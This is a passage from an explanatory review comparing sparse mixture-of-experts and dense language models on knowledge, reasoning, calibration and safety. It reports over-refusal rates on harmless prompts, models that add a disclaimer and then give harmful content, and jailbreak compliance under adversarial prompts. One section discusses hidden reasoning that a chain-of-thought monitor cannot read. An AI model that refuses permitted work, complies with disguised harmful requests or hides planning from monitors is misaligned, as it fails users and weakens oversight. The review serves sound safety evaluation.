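Jelassi and colleagues also trained 20-layer models on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary text or mathematics. On five tests of world knowledge, models with the same total number of parameters scored about the same, regardless of how many parameters were active. On commonsense and mathematics tests, sparse models did worse than dense models with the same total.

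They then compared models with equal perplexity, which comes closer to matching capability than comparing by size does. The sparse models did better than the dense ones on world knowledge and about the same on reasoning. The sparse models seem to reach the same prediction error by relying more on memory.

A further test supports this. The researchers gave the models 6,319 mathematics problems from their training data and the same number of similar, unseen problems. Above 159 million parameters, accuracy fell more on the unseen problems for sparse models than for dense ones. Part of the sparse models' apparent skill at mathematics was probably memory of specific problems.

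Each sparse model in these experiments ran exactly two experts per token, so active parameters could rise only with width, and it is unclear which of the two mattered. Nakamura and colleagues varied them separately. They trained 16-layer sparse models on 125 billion tokens, with 8 to 256 experts per layer and 2 to 16 experts running per token. Among models with the same training loss, those that ran more experts per token were better at mathematical reasoning. For a given number of active parameters, it made little difference whether they came from greater width or from more experts per token, which suggests that computation per token matters and not width alone.

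They also found that adding experts can reduce accuracy on some tasks. As they added experts but kept the number active fixed, prediction error kept falling and scores on the trivia test TriviaQA kept rising, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose and then fell. Programming tests showed a similar pattern, with sparser models doing better when few parameters were active and denser models doing best when many were.

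Two standard methods for improving reasoning raised GSM8K scores overall, but models with too many experts still did worse than models with fewer. In one experiment, the researchers had each model attempt every problem 128 times and took the most common answer. In another, they fine-tuned the models on mathematics with reinforcement learning.

The decline may not occur in today's large models. Reasoning was best at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, which for 125 billion tokens means a model of about 6 billion parameters. In larger models, each expert was probably trained on too little text. Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained on about 60 times as many tokens per parameter, so its experts are much less likely to have had too little. Nakamura and colleagues accept that with more text the best design could be sparser, even for reasoning. They also found that running more experts helps when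 models are compared at equal numbers of tokens per parameter, and this finding seems more likely to apply to current models.

Memory and reasoning are also hard to separate. Jelassi and colleagues treat HellaSwag, the test of plausible continuations, as a reasoning test, while Nakamura and colleagues treat it as a memory test. Most real tasks require both. A chemistry question, for example, may require the model to remember a reaction and carry out a calculation.

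### The pattern in small released models

*MobileMoE* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared sparse models that Meta developed for phones with other developers' small models on 14 tests. The sparse models' advantage over dense ones with similar numbers of active parameters was largest on knowledge and reading comprehension. The exception was reasoning, where they did worse than the dense Qwen3.5-2B, which has about twice as many active parameters as the largest of them, MobileMoE-L.

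Before fine-tuning on instructions, the sparse MobileMoE-L scored 58.1 on TriviaQA and the dense Qwen3.5-2B scored 32.6. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the dense model led by 48.2 to 37.8. The developers trained the models on different data, so architecture may explain only part of either gap. After fine-tuning, MobileMoE-L overtook Qwen3.5-2B on GSM8K, by 77.6 to 61.3, but stayed behind on BBH.

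The same tests include a more useful pair of models, both from the Allen Institute for AI. The dense OLMo 2 has 1.5 billion parameters, and the sparse OLMoE has 1.3 billion active parameters out of 6.9 billion total. After instruction tuning, they scored as follows.

| Test | Mainly measures | OLMo 2 (dense) | OLMoE (sparse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Factual recall | 37.6 | 54.1 |
| Natural Questions | Factual recall | 12.4 | 17.2 |
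| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 42.9 | 52.7 |
| BBH | Reasoning | 35.0 | 37.1 |
| GSM8K | Mathematical reasoning | 46.9 | 49.1 |

The two models are within about two points of each other on reasoning, but the sparse one leads by 5 to 17 points on knowledge, as the controlled experiments would predict. However, this is only one pair, and the models matched on mathematics only after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the dense model led on GSM8K by 38.6 to 12.3. The models also trained on different amounts of text, about 4 trillion tokens for OLMo 2 and 5 trillion for OLMoE.

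### Reasoning that a monitor cannot read

The number of active parameters may also affect how easily people can oversee a model. One way to catch a model planning something harmful is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. But a model can also work through some steps inside its layers without writing them down, and the more it can work out this way, the less its chain of thought reveals.

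The shortest-path experiment tested unwritten reasoning on a small scale, because the models had to give the path without writing out any steps first. Adding experts barely improved their performance. If large models are similar, a sparse model with 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters should be able to do less hidden planning than a dense model with 30 billion. On a hard task, it would have to write out more of its work, where a monitor could read it. This would be a safety advantage of sparse models, but finding paths through small graphs is very different from planning to deceive someone, so the prediction needs a direct test on large models.

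Such a test would have to account for depth, the number of layers. Layers run one after another, so a deeper model can carry out more steps before it produces its next token. If the dense model in a comparison also has more layers, depth alone could explain why it reasons better without writing out its steps. Depth can't explain the controlled results above, because Jelassi and colleagues used the same number of layers for every model within an experiment, and Nakamura and colleagues found the same rise and fall in reasoning when they varied the depth. It could still explain differences between released models, whose developers may choose different depths for their dense and sparse versions.

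### Equal reasoning, unequal knowledge

A sparse model will often recall more facts than a dense model that reasons equally well, because the sparse model usually needs more total parameters to reach the same reasoning score, and those parameters also store knowledge. For the closely matched Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-14B, the lines fitted in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* predict the sparse model would answer about 50 percent of the recall questions correctly and the dense one about 42 percent. Several small Qwen models recall less than their size suggests, so both figures may be too high, but the sparse model should still recall more.

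A safety comparison that matches models only on reasoning could therefore be distorted in either direction. The sparse model may look more truthful because it knows more of the answers, or more dangerous because its answers to harmful requests contain more useful detail.

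## How do paired models compare on harmful requests, truthfulness and robustness?

Sparse and dense models of roughly equal capability respond similarly to harmful requests. In the two most closely matched pairs tested, the overall difference is about one percentage point. Studies that match models by active or total parameters find larger gaps, but in opposite directions. The evidence on truthfulness and robustness is weaker because most of it comes from a single study of small, old models.

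### The first broad comparison

In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested how models answer harmful requests, whether their factual answers are right, and how well they handle difficult or unusual inputs. They used three sparse designs and paired each with a dense model.

| Sparse model | Experts run per layer | Active parameters | Dense match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch-base | 1 of 32 | 220M | T5-base |
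| MoLM-350M | 2 of 32 | 350M | Pythia-410M |
| MoLM-700M (two versions) | 2 or 4 of 32 | 700M | Pythia-1.4B |
| LlamaMoE-3B | 2 of 16 | 3B | OpenLlama-3B |
| LlamaMoE-3.5B (two versions) | 2 of 8 or 4 of 16 | 3.5B | OpenLlama-3B |

The models were paired loosely by active parameters. Pythia-1.4B uses twice as many parameters per token as MoLM-700M. None of the models has more than 3.5 billion active parameters, and all date from 2023 or earlier.

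The pairs also differ in how closely their training matches. Switch-base and T5-base have the same pre-training data, and MoLM and Pythia have similar data. LlamaMoE and OpenLlama have less in common. LlamaMoE's developers split the feed-forward layers of Meta's dense LLaMA-2-7B into experts and then continued training, while OpenLlama is an independent reproduction of the original Llama. If LlamaMoE does better than OpenLlama, the advantage may come from LLaMA-2 rather than from the mixture-of-experts design.

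### Harmful answers from models without safety training

Chen and colleagues left Switch-base and T5-base out of the tests of harmfulness and factual accuracy. They instruction-tuned all the other models for one pass on Alpaca, a set of about 50,000 instructions with answers, using the same learning rate and batch size. These shared settings may still suit dense models better than mixture-of-experts models, or the reverse.

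The researchers then gave the models 412 harmful or controversial requests from four datasets. Three automated systems scored the answers: a model trained to rate harmfulness from 0 to 4, Meta's Llama Guard classifier, and OpenAI's moderation service. The sparse and dense models had similar scores. The clearest difference was in the smallest pair, where MoLM-350M gave less harmful answers than Pythia-410M.

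This result is weak evidence about refusal as developers now train it. Chen and colleagues had removed the safety-related examples from Alpaca, so these models had no training in refusing requests. The test measured how harmful a model's answers are when it tries to follow every instruction.

In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers added 500 examples of harmful requests with refusals to the Alpaca data and repeated the training. Harmfulness scores fell for both kinds of model, but more for the sparse ones, and most for LlamaMoE. Safety examples made up only about 1 percent of the data, so this is evidence against the worry that scarce safety training fails to reach enough of a sparse model's experts. The evidence is limited because LlamaMoE-3B sends each token to 2 of 16 experts, so an average expert processes one token in eight, twice the share in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

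### More facts, but not always more truth

Chen and colleagues tested factual accuracy with Natural Questions and TruthfulQA. Natural Questions covers facts that people have looked up, and an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches a reference answer. TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA figures below are the share of a model's probability, across the answers it is offered, that falls on the true ones.

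| Sparse model / dense match | Natural Questions: sparse | Natural Questions: dense | TruthfulQA: sparse | TruthfulQA: dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoLM-350M / Pythia-410M | 3.74 | 1.77 | 37.12 | 38.89 |
| MoLM-700M, 4 experts / Pythia-1.4B | 5.48 | 2.99 | 37.82 | 38.10 |
| MoLM-700M, 2 experts / Pythia-1.4B | 7.01 | 2.99 | 35.00 | 38.10 |
| LlamaMoE-3B / OpenLlama-3B | 17.09 | 16.09 | 38.38 | 35.63 |
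| LlamaMoE-3.5B, 2 experts / OpenLlama-3B | 19.28 | 16.09 | 34.23 | 35.63 |
| LlamaMoE-3.5B, 4 experts / OpenLlama-3B | 19.92 | 16.09 | 37.42 | 35.63 |

All six sparse models did better than their dense matches on Natural Questions, but four of the six did worse on TruthfulQA. The Natural Questions result fits the finding that recall improves with total parameters, because each sparse model has far more parameters than its dense match.

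The second result could have the same cause. Earlier research found that larger dense models often do worse on TruthfulQA, presumably because they learn popular falsehoods along with facts. A sparse model with many total parameters could therefore gain on one test and lose on the other for reasons unrelated to routing. The losses are also small, and since TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, chance could explain a gap of a point or two.

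The differences in truthfulness scores can also reverse when the decoding method changes. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with a method that favors answers whose probability rises between a model's earlier layers and its final layer. Every model's score rose by about 18 to 24 points, and five of the six sparse models then beat their dense matches, including MoLM-350M, which scored 59.05 against Pythia-410M's 57.83. Because the direction of the difference depends on the decoding method, these scores are a poor basis for calling either architecture more truthful.

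Probes of newer models suggest that sparse models internally separate true statements from false ones less clearly than dense models of the same total size. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, the probe's error was 0.071 on the sparse Gemma 4 model, which has 26 billion parameters in total and 4 billion active. The trend for dense Gemma 4 models gives an error of 0.056 at 26 billion parameters and 0.131 at 4 billion. Interpolation on logarithmic axes puts the sparse model level with a dense model of about 15 billion parameters. The sparse Qwen3.5 model showed the same pattern.

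### Is the robustness gain more than an effect of size?

The strongest claim in *MoE-RBench* is that sparse models are more robust than dense ones. Chen and colleagues report average gains of 2.41 points on adversarial inputs and 1.92 points on shifted inputs.

In the adversarial test, the models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. People had written the difficult examples to fool strong language models, revising them over three rounds. In the shifted test, the models learned to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then had to classify the same reviews rewritten in other styles, such as tweets, poetry or Shakespearean English. Neither test involves requests for harmful help.

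Larger models usually do better at everything, so the researchers needed to show that the sparse models' gain did not come only from their greater total size. They argue that a size effect should be about as large on standard inputs as on difficult ones, but the sparse models' lead was larger on the difficult inputs. The first three rows below show the lead in points for each main pair, calculated from the accuracies in the paper. The last row compares two dense models of different sizes, which gives an idea of the effect of size alone.

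| Comparison | Adversarial | Standard version | Shifted | Standard version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch-base over T5-base | 2.10 | 1.01 | 1.45 | 0.70 |
| MoLM-350M over Pythia-410M | 2.62 | 1.26 | 2.38 | 2.00 |
| LlamaMoE-3B over OpenLlama-3B | 1.95 | 0.19 | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| Pythia-1.4B over Pythia-410M | 1.89 | 1.59 | 2.03 | 2.70 |

The reported average of 1.92 for shifted inputs matches the average of the first two pairs. Including LlamaMoE lowers it to 1.36. The three pairs' adversarial gains average 2.22, slightly below the reported figure.

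The last row gives the argument some support. More than tripling the size of a dense Pythia model improved its accuracy about as much on adversarial inputs as on standard ones, and less on shifted inputs. The sparse models' gains, by contrast, tended to be larger on the difficult inputs than on standard ones.

But part of the contrast comes from measuring gains in percentage points. Pythia-410M was already right on 88 percent of the standard sentences, which left little room for improvement, but on only 45 percent of the adversarial ones. MoLM-350M removed about 10 percent of Pythia's errors on the standard sentences and about 5 percent on the adversarial ones, so by that measure its advantage was larger on the standard test. The same reversal occurs for Switch-base, though not for LlamaMoE.

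Other tests in the same study are also less favorable to the argument. On sentence pairs, MoLM-350M beat Pythia-410M by only 0.3 points on new sources, compared with 1.7 on familiar ones. On sentiment, its lead was 2.9 points on new sources and 3.1 on familiar ones. Its lead was larger on new sources only in detecting toxic text, at 4.2 points compared with 3.1. Switch-base, however, had a larger lead on new sources in all three tasks.

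The size of these gaps also depends on fine-tuning settings, including the load-balancing loss, which dense models don't have. MoLM-350M trained on sentence pairs without this loss scored 45.16 on new sources, below Pythia-410M's 46.5. With a small load-balancing loss, it scored 47.31, above Pythia-410M.

So the argument makes total size a less complete explanation but does not rule it out. Ruling it out would require a dense model with as many total parameters as the sparse one. LLaMA-2-7B, from which LlamaMoE was built, would have been an ideal control because it has nearly the same number of total parameters and shares much of the same training, but the comparison does not include it.

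### One sparse Qwen3 model, two opposite results

Later studies tested models with real safety training. Fang's single-author manuscript *路由即对齐* ("Routing Is Alignment"), from March 2026, compared the sparse Qwen3-30B-A3B with the dense Qwen3-4B. The models are again matched by active parameters, 3 billion against 4 billion.

Both models refused all 50 harmful requests when Fang asked them plainly, and both wrongly refused 2 percent of harmless ones. They differed on adversarial prompts, which present a harmful request in a form meant to get past a model's refusals. With six fixed forms, the sparse model complied 6.9 percent of the time and the dense model 17.7 percent. When a second method tried ten strategies on each request, the sparse model complied with 20 percent of the 50 requests and the dense model with 44 percent.

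The second gap is uncertain because it rests on only 50 requests. A rough 95 percent interval for the 24-point difference runs from 6 to 42 points. For the first gap, Fang ran each model 900 times, but the last 600 runs probably add little evidence because they repeat the same 300 prompts at a setting that makes a model's output nearly deterministic. The dense model's rate was identical in all three repetitions.

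The first gap may also come mostly from a single form of prompt. Fang reports that every one of the 50 requests succeeded on the dense model with at least one of the six forms. But a rate of 17.7 percent on 300 prompts is only about 53 successes, so nearly every request must have succeeded with exactly one form. The simplest explanation is that the same form worked every time and the other five almost never did. In that case, the result shows that the dense model had one weakness that the sparse model largely lacked, not that sparse models resist adversarial prompts in general.

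Fang's scoring method also makes the results less certain. Fang searched the answers for 38 phrases that signal refusal and 8 that signal compliance, and counted every answer not judged a refusal as a success for the adversarial prompt. This counts confused or irrelevant answers as harmful compliance, and a small model may give more of them when a prompt is convoluted. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports that counting every non-refusal as harmful overstated the success of adversarial prompts by a factor of 2 to 3 in one setting and 6 to 16 in another.

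Keyword judges can also make the opposite mistake. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that larger Gemma 3 models sometimes open with an ethical disclaimer and then provide the harmful content in full. If the disclaimer contains one of the refusal phrases, a keyword judge may count the answer as safe. Both errors could favor the sparse model in Fang's comparison because it is the more capable model.

Fang also stored the models at different precisions, with 4 bits per parameter for the sparse model and 16 for the dense one, so that both would fit on one consumer graphics card. How this affected refusals is unknown, but its effect on ability may be small. A different sparse model of similar size, with 36 billion total parameters, averaged 85.3 on seven ability tests at 16 bits and 85.6 in a 4-bit version, according to *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial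 Intelligence.

The largest problem is the choice of dense model. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about seven and a half times as many total parameters as Qwen3-4B and scores well above it on ability tests. Fang's first explanation for the result is that the additional parameters might store safety training more redundantly, but a bigger dense model could have the same advantage.

*SAFEX* (2025) reports the opposite result in the same family. Under adversarial prompts, the refusal rate fell by 48.4 percentage points for the sparse Qwen3-30B-A3B and by 27.8 points for the dense Qwen3-32B. The two models match on total parameters, but the dense one is more capable.

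Neither study compares models of matched capability. The Qwen3 developers' tests put the sparse model closest to the dense 14B. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which compared prediction errors after fine-tuning, estimates that the sparse model is equivalent to a dense model of about 8.5 billion parameters. By either estimate, the 4B dense model in one study is too small for a match, and the 32B model in the other is too large.

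| | Fang | *SAFEX* |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Dense model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B |
| Roughly matched on | Active parameters | Total parameters |
| More capable model | Sparse | Dense |
| More resistant to adversarial prompts | Sparse | Dense |

In both studies, the more capable model resisted better. If resistance rises with capability among Qwen3 models, both results could be correct without sparsity having any effect of its own. The sparse model would fall between the 4B and 32B dense models in resistance, as it does on ability tests.

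That explanation is plausible but not established, because more capable models are not always safer. *SSP-Bench* found that unsafe responses were generally more common in larger models of the dense Gemma 3 family, with rates of 6.2 percent at 1 billion parameters, 8.6 percent at 4 billion, 15.6 percent at 12 billion and 14.5 percent at 27 billion. Among the K2-Horizon models, by contrast, the largest refused directly harmful requests more reliably than the smallest, scoring 0.976 compared with 0.873.

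The prompts could also explain the conflict. The two studies used different harmful requests and disguised them in different ways, and a model can resist one disguise but not another. Fang also limited answers to 512 tokens and does not state whether the models reasoned in writing before answering, which can change how often a model complies. Running the dense 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B models and the sparse model on the same prompts, with the same judge, would show how much of the conflict is due to size.

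### What happens when the routing is random

Fang also replaced the sparse model's router with one that sent each token to 8 of the 128 experts at random in every layer. The model's refusal rate on plain harmful requests fell from 100 percent to an average of 8.4 percent over 22 trials, with a range of 0 to 20 percent. Fang concludes that safety training is stored in the router's choices and not in the experts.

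Fang's random-routing experiment does not show that the model lost its safety behavior specifically. Random routing disrupts the learned routing that the model uses for everything, including grammar, so the model may produce nonsense. The judge would count nonsense as compliance because it contains no refusal phrases. Fang does not report checking whether the model could still answer ordinary questions. If it could not, the 8.4 percent figure measures a loss of language ability rather than of safety.

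Fang's summary measure has a related flaw, because it reflects how much the refusal rate varies between trials and not how far it falls. It divides the standard deviation of the refusal rate over the trials by the mean, which gives 0.057 / 0.084, or about 0.68. Fang treats anything above 0.5 as a sign that safety depends heavily on routing. But if every trial had produced a refusal rate of exactly 8.4 percent, the score would have been zero despite the same collapse in refusals.

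More selective changes had much less effect. Fang identified the five experts whose use differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. Blocking them left refusals at 100 percent, and forcing the model to use them lowered refusals to 95 percent. The model has 6,144 experts in 48 layers, so blocking five leaves at least 43 layers untouched. The unchanged refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that no group of experts matters for refusal.

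The router selected different experts for harmful and harmless prompts. On a scale where zero means identical use of experts, the average difference was 0.194, and the largest was 0.308, in layer 31. The router also selected from a somewhat narrower range of experts for harmful prompts. In the dense model, internal activity for the two kinds of prompt differed most in the first few layers, was nearly the same in the middle layers, and diverged again toward the end. These measurements show that both models process harmful and harmless prompts differently, but not that this difference controls refusal.

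### Harmful requests and over-refusal in closer pairs

Newer same-family pairs come closer to matched capability. *PsychoSafe* (Barmina, Torrielli et al., 2026) aims to make refusals more supportive for people in crisis. It mainly uses the dense Qwen3.5-27B but repeats two safety tests on the sparse Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with the same settings and judges.

SORRY-Bench measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, first as written and then in 19 reworded versions. The researchers used 403 of its 440 requests because the others also appeared in their training data. XSTest measures over-refusal with 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and also includes 200 similar prompts that are unsafe. The table gives percentages for each model as released, with no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation),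 and with the study's supportive system prompt.

| | Dense, no prompt | Sparse, no prompt | Dense, supportive prompt | Sparse, supportive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with harmful requests | 17.1 | 17.9 | 13.6 | 13.9 |
| Complied with reworded versions | 25.4 | 26.9 | 19.0 | 17.7 |
| Refused harmless prompts | 13.2 | 13.6 | 24.0 | 27.6 |
| Refused similar unsafe prompts | 59.0 | 59.5 | 78.5 | 67.0 |

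Without a system prompt, the two models differ by at most 1.5 points on every measure. Their compliance with the original requests differs by about 3 requests out of 403. The models are also vulnerable to the same kinds of rewording, except for one of the 19 kinds. On that one, the sparse model complied 12.9 percent of the time and the dense model 4.7 percent.

The only large gap appeared under the supportive system prompt, which raised the dense model's refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts by 19.5 points and the sparse model's by 7.5. The resulting gap was 11.5 points, plus or minus about 9, based on 200 prompts. The study made twelve comparisons (four measures under three system prompts), and chance alone would produce at least one gap this large in roughly one such study in ten. The gap could also be real, and the test is worth repeating because developers commonly rely on system prompts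 to make models safer.

Barmina and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on about 7,000 supportive refusals. Compliance with the reworded SORRY-Bench requests fell almost to zero, with 9 cases out of 22,971 for the dense model and 25 for the sparse one. These responses were garbled and contained no usable harmful content. However, with no system prompt, both models refused fewer unsafe XSTest prompts after fine-tuning. The refusal rate fell from 59.0 to 17.0 percent in the dense model and from 59.5 to 19.0 percent in the sparse one, apparently because the models had learned to refuse only prompts similar to their training examples.

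It is less clear how closely the two models match in capability. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) found that each completed 1 of 12 difficult runs, and that their Qwen3.6 successors each completed 4 of 12. With so few runs, even a considerable difference in ability could go unnoticed. On the truth probes, by contrast, the sparse Qwen3.5 model is about level with a dense model of 13 billion parameters, well below 27 billion. If the sparse model is somewhat less capable, the two models' similar refusal rates do not quite compare them at equal ability.

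### The best-matched pair so far

The K2-Horizon family has a better pair, a dense model with 32 billion parameters and a sparse one with 36 billion total and about 4 billion active. Both trained on the same 22 trillion tokens with the same pre-training recipe, then went through the same four stages of further training and a final round of fine-tuning on demonstrations. Their shared training removes most of the differences in data and distillation that complicate comparisons within the Qwen families.

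The two models are also unusually close in ability. Across seven tests of instruction following, mathematics, programming, science and reasoning, the sparse model averaged 89.4 and an early version of the dense model averaged 89.5. Their scores differed by no more than 1.6 points on any test.

For the safety evaluation, the developers gave each model the same 16,458 prompts from 88 tasks. The tasks cover harmful requests, adversarial prompts, privacy, bias, hate speech, over-refusal, truthfulness and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, first identified any harmful content in an answer and then compared it with the request. This method should avoid the main weaknesses of a keyword judge, which disclaimers and confused answers can mislead.

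The sparse model averaged 0.895 and the dense model 0.885 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is safer or more helpful depending on the task. With so many prompts, the gap of 0.010 is probably more than random variation in the answers, but it is tiny, and a second training run of either model could plausibly shift the average by as much. The family's 375-billion-parameter model, also sparse, scored 0.901. On adversarial prompts, the developers found that every model with at least 7 billion parameters scored close to the largest model's 0.918. This conflicts with both the large sparse advantage in Fang's study and the large sparse disadvantage in *SAFEX*.

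The pair is an imperfect test of sparse feed-forward layers because the models also differ in other ways. The sparse model applies expert routing to part of its attention, which most MoE models do not, and uses a different attention gate. It has 48 layers, compared with the dense model's 64, and is half as wide. These differences could cancel out an effect of the experts, though doing so almost exactly would take some coincidence.

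An overall average can also hide differences that cancel out. The largest K2-Horizon model and its predecessor, K2-V2, have the same average of 0.901, but K2-V2 scored higher on adversarial prompts (0.967 to 0.918) and far lower on over-refusal (0.637 to 0.800). K2-V2 resisted attacks better partly because it refused more requests in general, including many harmless ones. The average could likewise hide differences between the 32B and 36B models on bias or sycophancy, and none of the evaluation's ten domains is devoted to deception.

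Differences between model generations can be larger than any gap in the closely matched pairs. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* found that the success rate of adversarial prompts rose by 14.7 points from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, then fell by 21.3 points in Gemma 4. Comparing refusals across generations is therefore as risky as comparing ability.

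## Are sparse models as well calibrated, and do they know what they do not know?

In a large comparison from 2022, sparse models were much better calibrated than dense models with similar task scores. Those models had no post-training, which can change calibration completely. Among current models, both calibration and the tendency to answer "I don't know" vary far more between developers than between sparse and dense designs. None of the recent studies described here compares a sparse and a dense model from the same series at equal accuracy.

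### Measuring calibration

The expected calibration error averages the gap between accuracy (acc) and confidence (conf) over *M* groups of answers with similar confidence, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\right|.$$

Here *n<sub>m</sub>* is the number of answers in group *m*, and *N* is the total number of answers. A hypothetical model that answers 100 questions illustrates the calculation.

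| Confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 45 (90%) | 5 points |
| 80% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 20 points |
| 55% | 20 | 7 (35%) | 20 points |

The error is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.125, or 12.5 points.

A serious weakness of calibration error is that it can be zero even when a model's confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. This model gets 70 of the 100 questions right, so its calibration error would be zero if it gave every answer 70 percent confidence. The Brier score avoids this problem. It is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The model's original confidence levels score 0.184, while giving every answer 70 percent confidence would score 0.21.

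Researchers get the confidence itself in two main ways. For token-probability confidence, they read the scores a model gives to the possible answers before it writes one. If the answer is either A or B, with scores *l<sub>A</sub>* and *l<sub>B</sub>*, the probability of A is

$$p(A)=\frac{e^{l_A}}{e^{l_A}+e^{l_B}}.$$

If a model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, the softmax function converts these to a probability of 73 percent for A. Researchers can also measure stated confidence by asking the model how sure it is. This works on closed models too, but the model generates the number as text it has learned to write, and it may not match the token probabilities. A model can be well calibrated by one measure and badly calibrated by the other, so a comparison between architectures has to use the same measure for both.

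### The BIG-bench comparison

In 2022 the collaboration behind BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, compared sparse models with dense models that used the same computation. Fedus and colleagues report in their review that the sparse models scored about as well on 161 tasks as dense models would with twice the computation.

The collaboration also measured calibration on the multiple-choice tasks, using the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. Calibration improved with size for both sparse and dense models, and sparse models were as well calibrated as dense models that used ten times as much computation.

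Together, the two results allow a rough comparison at equal capability. A dense model needs about twice the computation of a sparse model to match its task score, and about ten times to match its calibration. Matching the sparse model's calibration therefore takes a dense model about five times as much computation as matching its score.

The resulting gap depends on how quickly calibration improves with size. If the calibration error of dense models fell by a third for every tenfold increase in computation, a fivefold increase would reduce it by about a quarter. If a dense model had an error of 0.12, a sparse model of matched capability would then have an error of about 0.09. That would be a real advantage, but much smaller than a factor of ten.

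The factor of five is uncertain because the two results come from different sets of tasks. The sparse models may have gained more on the multiple-choice tasks than on all 161 tasks. If their accuracy on the multiple-choice tasks equaled that of dense models with five times the computation, their calibration advantage beyond accuracy would be only a factor of two. The accuracy and calibration error of individual pairs would settle this, but the review does not give them.

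It also doesn't explain the advantage. Sparse models store more facts than dense models that use the same computation, so they may have been right more often when they were confident. Averaging several networks' predictions often improves calibration. An MoE layer similarly combines several experts' outputs, but it does so inside the network, before the model makes a prediction.

### What post-training does to confidence

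Unlike the models in the BIG-bench comparison, nearly all models in use today have gone through post-training. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) studied how post-training affects confidence in up to 20 open models, sparse and dense.

In their first experiment, the models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and the researchers took the probability of that letter as the model's confidence. Instruction tuning made calibration worse in most model families, Mistral's being the main exception. Many tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter for almost every question, whether or not the answer was right. Müller and colleagues point out that rescaling the probabilities afterward cannot fix this, because the confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

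Reasoning models split into two groups, each containing both sparse and dense models. Some settled on one answer early in their reasoning, and their probabilities collapsed as they had in instruction-tuned models. Others weighed several answers and were calibrated about as well as the models they were built from, or better.

| | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence collapsed | GPT-OSS | Magistral |
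| Confidence stayed informative | Qwen3-30B-A3B Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 70B and Qwen 32B |

Architecture therefore cannot explain the split. Müller and colleagues found that the differences vary by developer rather than by scale or architecture. They suspect that the cause is training methods, which the developers mostly do not disclose. A sparse model that is well calibrated before post-training could easily lose its advantage over a dense model whose developer used a better method.

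In the second experiment, five sparse and seven dense models wrote full answers to science and mathematics questions. Among the instruction-tuned models, stated confidence had no clear relation to accuracy. Most models gave one of a few high confidence scores regardless of the question. GPT-OSS did somewhat better on the hardest tests, and the researchers attribute this to its training.

The researchers had each model answer the same question ten times and used the share of answers that agreed as its confidence, so eight matching answers meant 80 percent confidence. This measure was well calibrated for both architectures and across model families, but it takes ten times as much compute and fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. An evaluator could use it to compare a sparse and a dense model when their stated confidence is uninformative.

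### Why accuracy has to match

Even when confidence is informative, a difference in accuracy can look like a difference in calibration. This happens because of the hard-easy effect, which psychologists described in people in the 1970s. Overconfidence is greatest on hard tests and shrinks or turns into underconfidence on easy ones, because confidence falls less than accuracy as tests get harder.

Suppose a model's average confidence rises by only 5 points for every 10-point rise in its accuracy, and the two are equal at 90 percent. At 50 percent accuracy, its average confidence is 70 percent, so it is overconfident by 20 points. At 70 percent accuracy, its average confidence is 80 percent, so it is overconfident by 10. If two models both followed this pattern and scored 50 and 70 percent on the same test, the first would be twice as overconfident as the second. The second would seem more aware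 of its limits only because it answered more questions correctly.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in 11 models. Across all tests, the models' reported confidence averaged 88 percent, while their accuracy was 79 percent. The models were overconfident on hard logic questions from a law school admission test but mostly underconfident on easier science questions.

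To vary difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers built a test called LifeEval. A model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the actual probability. Guessing the age at death of a man who has reached 80 is easy to within 20 years, but guessing a newborn's to within one year is very hard. On the one-year questions, the models reported 34.2 percent confidence on average when the true figure was 9.6 percent.

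LifeEval also provides a rare comparison at nearly equal scores. The last column shows how many points overconfidence rises for each one-point rise in difficulty.

| Model | Kind | Score | Average confidence | Calibration error | Rise with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Sparse | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.124 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Dense | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Sparse, reasoning | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.05 |

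The sparse DeepSeek-V3 is better calibrated than the dense Llama model, with an error 0.061 lower, or about a third. DeepSeek-R1 has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, but its error is a further 0.093 lower. Reasoning and the training for it can therefore affect calibration more than the difference between DeepSeek-V3 and the Llama model, which also come from different developers.

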